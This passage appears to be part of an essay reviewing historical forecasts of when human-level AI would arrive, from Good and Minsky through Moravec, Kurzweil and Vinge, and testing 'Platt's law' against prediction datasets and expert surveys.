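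I. J. Good gave several dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed that the "intelligence explosion" would come in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years.

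Good (1962) reasoned from evolution. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form, so he concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that people could then build the equivalent of a baby with many times the money, and a baby Newton with a small percentage more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a better one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) added an economic argument. Good thought that building a machine with merely ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but that for double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and thought an ultraintelligent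 machine would be worth far more.

Even if Good was right about all of these steps, they come after the lizard, and he gave no reason to expect the lizard by a particular year. He offered 1978 only "for what it is worth". Between 1962 and 1970 he moved his central date sixteen years later, so it was eight years further away at the end of that period than at the start.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he was convinced that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". His evidence was that programs could already play games, learn to play them, handle abstract mathematics and deal with ordinary English. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his date falls between 1992 and 1997.

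### How common the optimism was

The most extravagant forecast from this period may have been invented. In a November 1970 *Life* article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years, and that its powers would be incalculable a few months after it began educating itself. Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called the quotation "made up".

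Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust Darrach, who misspelled Shakey's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could hardly get down a straight corridor. One of the researchers complained that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context.

Minsky's own account is hard to check, though. He recalled sharing the view of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could trace McCarthy's use of such a range only to 1977, and Minsky's endorsement of it only to 1981. By both dates, researchers in the field had become somewhat more cautious. According to Moravec, McCarthy had founded his Stanford project in 1963 aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

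Muehlhauser concludes that the optimism was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers have exaggerated how common and confident it was. Only five of the 65 forecasts in the collection he examined came from the earliest AI scientists. The great majority of early publications in the field contain no forecast of when human-level AI might arrive. Perhaps these researchers privately agreed with Simon, but sceptics also have less reason to publish a date.

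In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% in more than fifty.

They also failed to convince some well-informed outsiders. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, that his general picture of computing was almost completely false. Pierce answered him point by point and wasn't persuaded. Minsky then offered to bet that the IBM 704, a computer from the mid-1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce asked, "How long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

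Muehlhauser counts Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, among the cautious, because Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they ever came. But Mitchell quotes Shannon in 1961 as confidently expecting something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" within ten or fifteen years. A robot could fit that description and still fall well short of a human mind, so the two statements don't quite contradict each other, but they make it hard to cite him on either side.

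The most thorough critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* in 1965 for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He wrote that programs succeeded quickly on simple cases and then stalled, while researchers treated the early success as evidence that the rest would follow. He argued that people cope with ambiguity and notice what matters without running through explicit rules, and that the programs of the time had no equivalent ability. He later used the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that any improvement is progress along a continuum that ends in true AI. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

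Muehlhauser had expected to side with the AI researchers who dismissed Dreyfus. After reading the report, he decided that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus weakened his case by saying that things were impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed in the usual way of the time. But the narrower claim is enough to undermine Simon's and Minsky's dates, because both men assumed that existing methods would keep improving until they reached the goal.

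Muehlhauser admits that he read Dreyfus knowing how the next fifty years had turned out. He guesses that if he had studied the question for fewer than fifteen hours in the 1960s, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. After more than forty hours, he thinks his view would probably have been closer to Pierce's.

### Reading a date off the price of computers

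After about 1973, few AI researchers discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply the rules a human specialist uses in a narrow field. Muehlhauser's collection contains only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolate computing power.

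The collection leaves out Ray Solomonoff, who asked in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985) what would happen once machines could do the work of the whole AI research community. Suppose they need four years to double their own speed. The next doubling then takes two years, the one after that takes one, then six months, and 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8, so after eight years the formula reaches what he called the "infinity point". This is the hyperbola again. The eight years start only when the machines match the researchers, and estimating when that will happen still requires another method.

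Moravec's method was to estimate the brain's computing power, extend the price trend of computers, and read off the year when the two meet. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, because researchers understand its function well and robot vision programs do something similar. It picks out edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each, so

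1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If it does about as much computation for its size as the retina, it performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec tested his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of that power when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak test, because nobody had measured how much Kasparov could apply, and a tenth or a three-hundredth might have sounded just as plausible.

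Next comes the price. Moravec argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, because nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he reckoned that personal computers in 1999 were a million times too weak. A million is about twenty doublings. The power one could buy for a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every two years before that. The following dates come from applying each of these rates to several estimates of the brain:

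| Brain's power (instructions per second) | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2016 | 2024 | 2032 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2022 | 2034 | 2046 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2029 | 2044 | 2059 |

Moravec put the date in the 2020s. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by only three to seven years, which makes the method attractive. The doubling time of computer power matters more, and a forecaster can't know whether it will hold. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used the same approach with several brain estimates, the highest about 10¹⁷ operations per second, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century.

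Moravec had been making such calculations since 1974, and his dates had changed considerably. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) traces the changes. The row for 1988 is based on his book of that year, *Mind Children*.

| Estimate made | Brain's power | Machine he had in mind | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
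| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | In about twenty years |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | Before 2030 |

Between 1974 and 1998, Moravec's forecast moved from about 1984 to about 2030. His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, which accounts for between six and seven doublings of computing power per dollar, or ten to thirteen years if each takes eighteen months to two years. The budget he assumed fell from perhaps $3 billion to $1,000, which accounts for more than twenty doublings, or 32 to 43 years. Most of the delay therefore came from Moravec giving up hope that a government would pay for something like the Apollo programme. Between 1988 and 1998 his forecast hardly changed, even though he raised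 his estimate of the brain's power tenfold, because the price of computing had started to fall faster.

His earliest calculation was more hopeful about software than it might seem. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) compared building AI to building aircraft. With enough engine power even a shingle will fly, and engineers can refine the wings afterwards. He thought the AI research of his day was like trying to design an ideal aircraft without an engine.

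Moravec later supported this with the history of the field. General computing power grew 100,000-fold from 1960 to 1990, but the machines available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions per second because more groups had to share shrinking budgets. When those machines began doubling in power every year after 1990, robots began to drive across the country and programs began to recognise speech. Hanson asked him whether giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would then speed up AI. Moravec's history is fairly good evidence that weak computers held the field back, but it doesn't establish that a computer as powerful as the brain would be sufficient.

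Yudkowsky objects to Moravec's forecast in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue with an imaginary Moravec. He says the date AGI arrives depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec's graph shows only the first of these. Someone who knew exactly how to build a mind might need far less computing power than a brain has, while someone who didn't might fail even with far more.

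The dialogue unfairly credits Moravec with predicting strong AI for about 2010. That was his date for a supercomputer with enough power, and he expected humanlike machines only once the hardware was cheap. In *Rise of the Robots* he predicted robots with the abilities of a lizard by 2010 and of a human by 2040. Good had thought that matching a lizard was most of the problem, but Moravec allowed another thirty years to get from lizard to human abilities.

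Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up better than most of the dates in this section. By 2004, a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers in Virginia that cost about $6 million could do more than 10¹³ operations a second, which met his 1988 forecast for supercomputers six years early. Graphics cards costing less than $1,000 have exceeded 10¹⁴ operations a second since about 2020, counting the low-precision arithmetic that AI programs mostly use. A card isn't a whole computer, and Moravec was counting general-purpose instructions, so this is only a rough success.

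Kurzweil used the same method but a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. This is 200 times Moravec's figure, yet Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2020, because he thought the doubling time for computing power would keep shrinking. He allowed most of another decade for the software, which he expected to come largely from scanning and copying the brain, and predicted human-level machines by 2029.

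*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) keeps Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI and adds a singularity in 2045. Kurzweil calculated that by then $1,000 would buy about 10²⁶ calculations a second, roughly the capacity of all human brains combined. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines would have a billion times that capacity. The billionfold threshold is arbitrary, and a millionfold threshold would have put the singularity about ten years earlier, assuming computing power per dollar doubled every year.

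### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge's 1993 essay gives several time frames. In the abstract, Vinge says people will have the technological *means* to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In the main text, he says it will be created within thirty years. He would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is 37 years after the essay. Later he says he would be more comfortable viewing these events from a distance of a thousand years "instead of twenty".

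Vinge gave the range in answer to Charles Platt, who had complained that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. The complaint survives only as a sentence in Vinge's essay, credited to a private communication. It fairly describes the period since Good and Simon, but it doesn't mean that each enthusiast had said "thirty years", and most hadn't. The half-joking rule known as Platt's law makes the stronger claim that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years ahead.

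Vinge based his date largely on Moravec's 1988 book. He also described a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's range. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another thought single neurons might be so powerful that computers were as much as ten billion times too weak. If computer power doubled every eighteen months, the first gap would take fifteen years to close and the second up to fifty. Vinge thought that if the second group was right, there might never be a singularity, because hardware would stop improving before it matched the brain.

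Vinge's dates are in some tension with his reasoning. He expected the software to involve many false starts, so that the machines would arrive only when hardware was substantially *more* powerful than the brain. If hardware might not match the brain until 2032, he had little reason to be surprised by an arrival after 2030. His dates make sense only if he expected hardware to match the brain fairly early in the workshop's range, or expected one of his other routes to superhuman intelligence to come first.

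Vinge annotated his 1993 essay in 2003, and the notes appear in Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*. Beside the range he wrote, "I still think this time-range statement is reasonable." He left the upper limit at 2030, whereas a receding forecast would have moved it to 2040. The longest wait he allowed had therefore shrunk from 37 years to 27.

He thought he had missed the strongest argument against a singularity, that people might build powerful enough hardware but never learn to organise it. He presented this as a semi-whimsical law that the greatest possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If hardware doubles every two years, software then improves by only a fixed amount in the same period, and there is no explosion. He advised people to watch how well programmers coped with very large projects and applied ideas from biology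 to massively parallel systems. Neural networks, which engineers loosely modelled on the brain and now run on many processors at once, are a good example of applying biology in this way.

Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023 without any machine that people generally accepted as superhuman. The abstract is harder to judge, since one could argue that the *means* existed in 2023 and people hadn't yet worked out how to use them. The range from 2005 to 2030 has a few years left.

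### What became of the dates

The outcomes below are as of October 2026.

| Forecaster and year | Exact target | Arrival date | Distance in years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Interrogators right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | 50 | Missed; met in 2025 |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer as world chess champion | 1967 | 10 | Missed; met in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | 20 | Missed |
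| Good, 1962 | A machine that sets off an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | 35 | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | 14–34 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | Problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | About 1992–1997 | 25–30 | Missed |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Infinity point | Eight years after machines match AI researchers, in the example above | Not fixed | Open |
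| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations a second for $10 million | Before 2010 | 22 | Met by 2004 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | 12–37 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions a second for $1,000 | Before 2030 | About 30 | Roughly met, for low-precision arithmetic |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level machines | 2029 | 30 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | 40 | Open |

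In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported results from playing Turing's game with GPT-4.5, OpenAI's language model, which they had instructed to play a humanlike character. In five-minute conversations, interrogators took the model for the human 73% of the time.

Simon's ten-year forecast for chess took forty years to come true, and Turing's fifty-year forecast took seventy-five. The two men were wrong by similar amounts, thirty and twenty-five years, although Turing was looking five times as far ahead. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern. Neither target was human-level AI, and Deep Blue, which met Simon's, could only play chess.

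## Has the predicted distance really stayed constant?

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue, turns Charles Platt's complaint about AI enthusiasts into a law that any AI forecast will put strong AI thirty years after the date of the forecast. Yudkowsky suspected that Vinge, who knew of the complaint, had written "within thirty years" partly to make fun of himself.

Platt's law is false if taken literally, since Simon predicted AI in twenty years and Turing predicted success at his imitation game in fifty. But it combines two claims that could be true of forecasts on average. The first is that they put AI about thirty years away, and the second is that this distance doesn't shrink as time passes. Either could be true without the other. For example, if forecasters always said "fifty years", only the second would be true.

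### Receding dates and fixed dates

To test whether the distance shrinks, one can plot each forecast's distance against the year it was made and fit a straight line. If the predicted arrival date moves b years later for every year that passes, the slope of the line is b − 1. The slope is 0 if the date recedes as fast as time passes (b = 1) and −1 if the date stays fixed (b = 0).

| Year of forecast | Receding date | Distance | Fixed date | Distance |
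|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2000 | 30 | 2040 | 70 |
| 1990 | 2020 | 30 | 2040 | 50 |
| 2010 | 2040 | 30 | 2040 | 30 |

The distance to the fixed date falls by 40 years over 40 years. The two forecasts for 2010 are identical, so nobody can tell from a single forecast whether its date is fixed or receding.

The predicted distance shrank in Kurzweil's forecasts and grew in Good's. Kurzweil kept to 2029 from 1999 to 2005, so the distance fell by one year for each year that passed, a slope of −1. Good's date moved sixteen years later between 1962 and 1970, which added eight years to the distance over eight years, a slope of +1.

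### Ninety-five forecasts

The best-known collection of AI forecasts comes from the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled it by searching the literature, and found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, 95 of which gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used these to test whether forecasters always put AI 15 to 25 years away, a somewhat shorter interval than the thirty years in Platt's law.

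Stuart Armstrong first reduced each forecast to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. For a group of experts, he used the median expert's answer. Some forecasters gave dates only for machines slightly below human level or far above it. He didn't adjust those dates, because the list had about equal numbers of each.

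Phrases like "within thirty years" were harder to convert to a single date, because Armstrong had to guess whether the speaker meant a range or a deadline. Vinge's 1993 abstract, for example, points to 2023, thirty years ahead, if the phrase is a deadline, but to 2008, fifteen years ahead, if it is a range and the midpoint is used. His range of 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017, 24 years ahead. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong admits that the list also includes his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he no longer believed and had classed as a non-expert's.

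The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) they classed as non-expert. This was the most common range, but it doesn't include thirty years, and nearly two-thirds of the forecasts fell outside it. The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed had a similar spread of distances. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no different from amateurs, and that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. They had expected little of the experts, because people develop good judgement where they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and nobody gets feedback on when human-level AI will arrive until it does.

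The comparison between experts and amateurs rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date. One entry in it, "expert authority", seems to have meant that the forecaster relied on the unexplained judgement of an expert, either themselves or someone else. Exactly 62 forecasts had that label. As a result, Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared at least once as an expert and at least once as a non-expert. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, was classed as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was not. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title as Grace's, confirmed the error and pointed out that she could spot it because he and Armstrong had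 made their data public.

Armstrong then compared four groups, using categories from Grace's research project, AI Impacts. "AGI researchers" are people who work directly on artificial general intelligence rather than on narrower problems.

| Group | Forecasts 10–25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
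| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still favored a distance of 10 to 25 years. But the groups are tiny (the 54% is seven people out of thirteen), and the preference is slight among ordinary AI researchers, who were nearly as likely to predict that AI was more than 75 years away.

The comparison with failed forecasts has a different problem, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains with a simple case. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person forecast ten years, another twenty and a third thirty. By the end of 2010, all three ten-year forecasts have failed, but only two of the twenty-year forecasts and one of the thirty-year forecasts have. The failed forecasts are shorter on average than the rest, even though forecasters' habits haven't changed. If the failed forecasts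 on a real list are *no* shorter than the rest, then later forecasters must have begun to give shorter distances. Taken at face value, Armstrong and Sotala's finding is therefore evidence against the similarity they inferred from it, though 15 failures are too few to make it strong evidence.

### The same list, cleaned

AI Impacts also edited the list, and its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the 95 forecasts became 65. The editors removed duplicates, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, entries that weren't about general AI, and survey results, which the original list had counted as one forecast per survey. They also added a few forecasts that Wang and Potter had missed.

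They also dated each forecast by the earliest year by which the person had implied that AI was more likely than not, because Armstrong's midpoint rule puts "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart. On this measure the median distance is thirty years, as Platt's law predicts. But the measure tends to give dates that are too late. Someone who expects AI in 2030 and agrees that it will exist by 2060 is recorded as 2060, so the real median is probably somewhat less than thirty.

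The correlation between the year of a forecast and its distance is 0.13. A correlation near 0 fits a receding date, since the distance would have no tendency to rise or fall, but the support is limited because most of the forecasts were made within about twenty years of one another. Suppose the years of the forecasts typically differ from their average by ten years, and the distances by fifty. If forecasters were all scattered around one fixed date, the correlation would be only −10/50, or −0.2, because their wide disagreement would hide most of the trend. The actual figure is closer to the 0 expected for a receding date than to the −0.2 expected for a fixed one, but a handful of extreme forecasts could account for the difference.

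AI Impacts also compared forecasts from before 2000 with later ones. For any given number of years, the share of forecasters who expected AI within that time differs by at most 15 percentage points between the two periods, which could easily be chance. However, all six forecasts from before 1980 are shorter than the median of thirty years. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 2⁶, or 1.6%, but this assumes nobody chose 1980 as the dividing line after seeing the data. If the difference is real, the predicted distance grew after the 1970s.

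Published predictions also may not reflect what researchers as a whole believed. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others will leave it out. The published dates would then have a median in the 2020s, even though half of the ten expect AI after 2050. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* adds that people who think AI is near are more likely to enter the field, and puts the effect of such biases at decades.

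To gauge the size of the problem, AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. The surveys gave dates about a decade later, although in three of the seven the survey's date was within the range of the matching statements.

A bias that always shortens the predicted distance by ten years doesn't affect the slope, but the filter in the ten-books example could, because it moves with the calendar. If private opinions are spread over a century or more, and people publish only the dates that fall in the next few decades, the published forecasts will stay at about the same distance however the private ones change.

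Armstrong and Sotala were right that forecasters disagree enormously, and forecasters still mildly prefer dates 10 to 25 years ahead. But the type of forecaster does make a difference. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median date is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. This doesn't show that either group forecasts well.

### Just in time to live forever

In 2006, Kevin Kelly argued that the singularity is always near. A year later, in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, he offered a more personal explanation for the predicted dates. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had noticed that some of her male colleagues hoped to become immortal by copying their minds into computers. They expected a superhuman AI to work out how, so they only had to live until someone built one. In a 1993 talk in Linz, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she took people who had publicly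 predicted when this copying would be possible and plotted their predicted dates against the years they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the dates matched for everyone.

Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data. The journalist Joel Garreau later noticed the same hope and suggested it applied to other technologies too. Kelly named a law after them: "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point." The point is the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive.

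If this law were true, it could also explain a constant predicted distance. Each person's predicted date would stay fixed, but new forecasters would keep replacing old ones. As long as the average forecaster was fifty and expected to live to eighty, the average forecast would be about thirty years away.

Kelly collected every prediction of the singularity he could find, along with the forecasters' birthdates. In half the cases, not most, the singularity would arrive before the forecaster died, and he reached half only by assuming that everyone would live to 100. He hadn't researched predictions about other technologies. He also wasn't surprised that the average predicted date, 2040, was when his own generation would be dying. But he gives that generation's birth year as about 1950 and its lifespan as about 80 years, which would put its deaths around 2030.

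Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter version of the law, that people predict AI will arrive around the time they expect to die. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy in 55 cases, and the predicted date fell within five years of the expected death in only 12 of them (22%). If the dates were spread evenly over the thirty years before and after the expected death, about one in six would fall that close by chance, so the law would explain very few of the 12 matches.

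This test doesn't refute Kelly's own version, which requires only that AI arrive before the forecaster dies. AI Impacts' figures fit that version less well. Older forecasters have fewer years left, so under either version they should predict shorter distances, but in the cleaned list the correlation between age and distance is −0.017, practically zero.

### What the surveys found

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the organisers choose whom to ask, and people can answer even if they have no exciting date to announce. The table gives the main surveys up to 2019. The median is the middle answer or, where the survey asked for probabilities, the year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance.

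| Survey | Sample | What machines would have to do | Median date | Distance in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 (published 1973) | 67 British and American computer scientists | Show intelligence at adult human level | About 2022 | 50 |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 answers at a conference for the field's 50th anniversary | Simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 | More than 50 |
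| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | Reach human-level machine intelligence | 2050 | 39 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 | 28 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2058 | 42 |
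| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 machine-learning researchers | Do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 | 41 |

Donald Michie's poll apparently offered 5, 10, 20, 50 and "more than 50" years as answers. The median answer was 50, but respondents could not have chosen 35. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints his results as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people.

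AI Impacts lists the AI@50 median as 2056, but that is the earliest it could be, because only 19% of the participants chose fifty years or less. Another 41% chose more than fifty years, and 41% chose "never".

Müller and Bostrom's survey has the shortest distance mainly because of whom they asked. They polled people at a conference on the philosophy of AI (median date 2048), people at AGI conferences (2040), members of the Greek association for AI (2050), and the 100 most cited authors in the field (2050). The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses and pulled the overall median down to 2040. If they had polled only the most cited authors, the distance would have been 37 years, close to the distances in the surveys before and after it.

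The 2058 in the table comes from Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), who recalculated the 2016 survey's results by their own method in *Forecasting AI Progress*. The two surveys had similar samples, so they make the cleanest comparison. Over the three years between them, the predicted date moved two years later, so the predicted distance fell by one year.

Zhang and colleagues also asked 49 of the 2016 respondents again. These respondents' combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, so the predicted wait for AI grew by eleven years in about three years. With so few people, the change could be due to chance. Still, this is the only case here in which the same people answered the same question twice.

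Across all six surveys, the predicted distance is steadier than the predicted date. If we count AI@50 as 2056, the distances range over 22 years and the dates over 38. A straight line fitted to the distances by survey year has a slope of about −0.26, which is much closer to the 0 of a constant distance than to the −1 of a fixed date. But this result depends almost entirely on Michie's poll. Without it, the distances range over 22 years and the dates over 20, and the slope is about −0.45, almost halfway between 0 and −1, so the surveys from 2006 to 2019 don't show which was steadier.

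The wording of the question affected the predicted distance more than the passing of time did. Zhang and colleagues asked some people for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and others for the chance that it would arrive within a given number of years. People asked for a year gave distances 57% shorter than people asked for a chance. The definitions in the table also differ, and a machine that can do most jobs as well as a typical person should arrive sooner than one that does every task better and more cheaply.

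Five of the six surveys have a median distance of about forty years or more, which gives little support to the number thirty. AI Impacts, which looked at a different selection, found that medians of twenty to forty years were common in surveys after 2005. The computer scientists Michie surveyed were much more cautious than the six people whose public forecasts from before 1980 are on the cleaned list. Judging by the surveys, the distance seems to have shrunk somewhat since 1972, while public statements suggest that it grew.

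### What would a constant distance prove?

Yudkowsky brought up Platt's law to criticise Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. She had estimated when there would be enough computing power to train a human-level machine, with a median of about 2050. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky predicts that two years before the end of the world somebody will publish another such estimate that puts AI thirty years away, and that it will be just as informative as the others. He adds that he had been wondering which adjustable parameters let the model hit thirty years so exactly.

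Yudkowsky's imaginary opponents from Open Philanthropy reply that a sound method might have pointed to 2050 in any year, and that they happened to use it in 2020. They add that they tried to show this by applying the method to earlier years. On the graph, they are claiming a slope of −1. This is the right sort of answer, since a method that gives a fixed date doesn't follow Platt's law, even if that date happens to be thirty years away. Yudkowsky wasn't satisfied, because people who already know how a trend turned out can always find a method that would have predicted it. He doubted that anyone in the past would have picked that method.

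Scott Alexander (2022) checked the law against three earlier forecasts. He counted 22 years for Moravec's (1988 to 2010), 22 for Kurzweil's (2001 to 2023) and 30 for Vinge's, and concluded that the law wasn't exact. But 2010 and 2023 were when Moravec and Kurzweil expected the hardware, and both expected human-level machines later.

Alexander also discusses a test by Matthew Barnett, who drew Platt's law as a line through the forecasts AI Impacts had collected. The line fitted quite well by eye. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, objected that judging by eye ignores outliers, so Barnett fitted a line by ordinary least squares, which matched the law much less closely. It implied that a forecast made in 2020 should be more than thirty years ahead. Least squares gives outliers a lot of weight because it squares each error. Armstrong's 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, for instance, misses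 Platt's line by 170 years, and would count as much as 289 forecasts that miss it by ten.

Barnett then left out every forecast later than 2100, a cut-off he admitted was arbitrary. The new line was reasonably close to Platt's, with a median distance of 25 years. Leaving out the latest dates shortens the typical distance. It also biases the line towards a fixed date, because a forecaster in 1960 could look 140 years ahead and a forecaster in 2020 only 80. The slope still fitted the law fairly well despite this bias, which is a small point in the law's favour.

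Alexander considered two weaker versions of the law. The first is that the average predicted date moves back about a year per year, which he thought was roughly true if one compares 1960 with the present, but not obviously true after 1980. The second is that forecasts average about thirty years, which he also thought was roughly true but didn't find damning, because forecasts must have some average. He put Cotra's median at 2052, a distance of 32 years, and wondered whether that was far enough from Barnett's 25 years to show that she wasn't following the law.

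Karnofsky's main reply was that Yudkowsky had judged the earlier forecasts by the wrong standard. He considered "a few decades" a much better answer than most people's view that human-level AI was nowhere close and could be ignored. He called Moravec's forecast impressive for a technology that nobody knew how to build, so he saw nothing embarrassing in Cotra's report resembling it. He added that people who had studied the report didn't all settle on thirty years. His own median was forty, and some people he knew were at fifteen or less.

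How impressive Moravec's forecast looks depends on when the machines arrive. Karnofsky took Moravec to have predicted 2010 to 2020, which is 22 to 32 years after 1988. Karnofsky himself expected transformative AI around 2060, 72 years after 1988. If he is right, the wait will be more than twice as long as Moravec predicted. Karnofsky's defence of Moravec would be much stronger if the machines arrived around 2030. He is right, though, that a forecast can be too early and still be more useful than the common opinion of its time.

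In the comments, readers disagreed about whether Platt's law mattered to Yudkowsky's argument. One called it superfluous, because Yudkowsky mentions Platt only a few times in some 20,000 words and his objections to comparing computers with brains would be just as good if nobody had ever predicted AI in thirty years. Another replied that Cotra could have got almost any date from her model by adjusting its many parameters, and that the law was evidence that an unconscious bias had guided her choices. He said there would be less reason to suspect this if the typical forecast had been ten or sixty years away.

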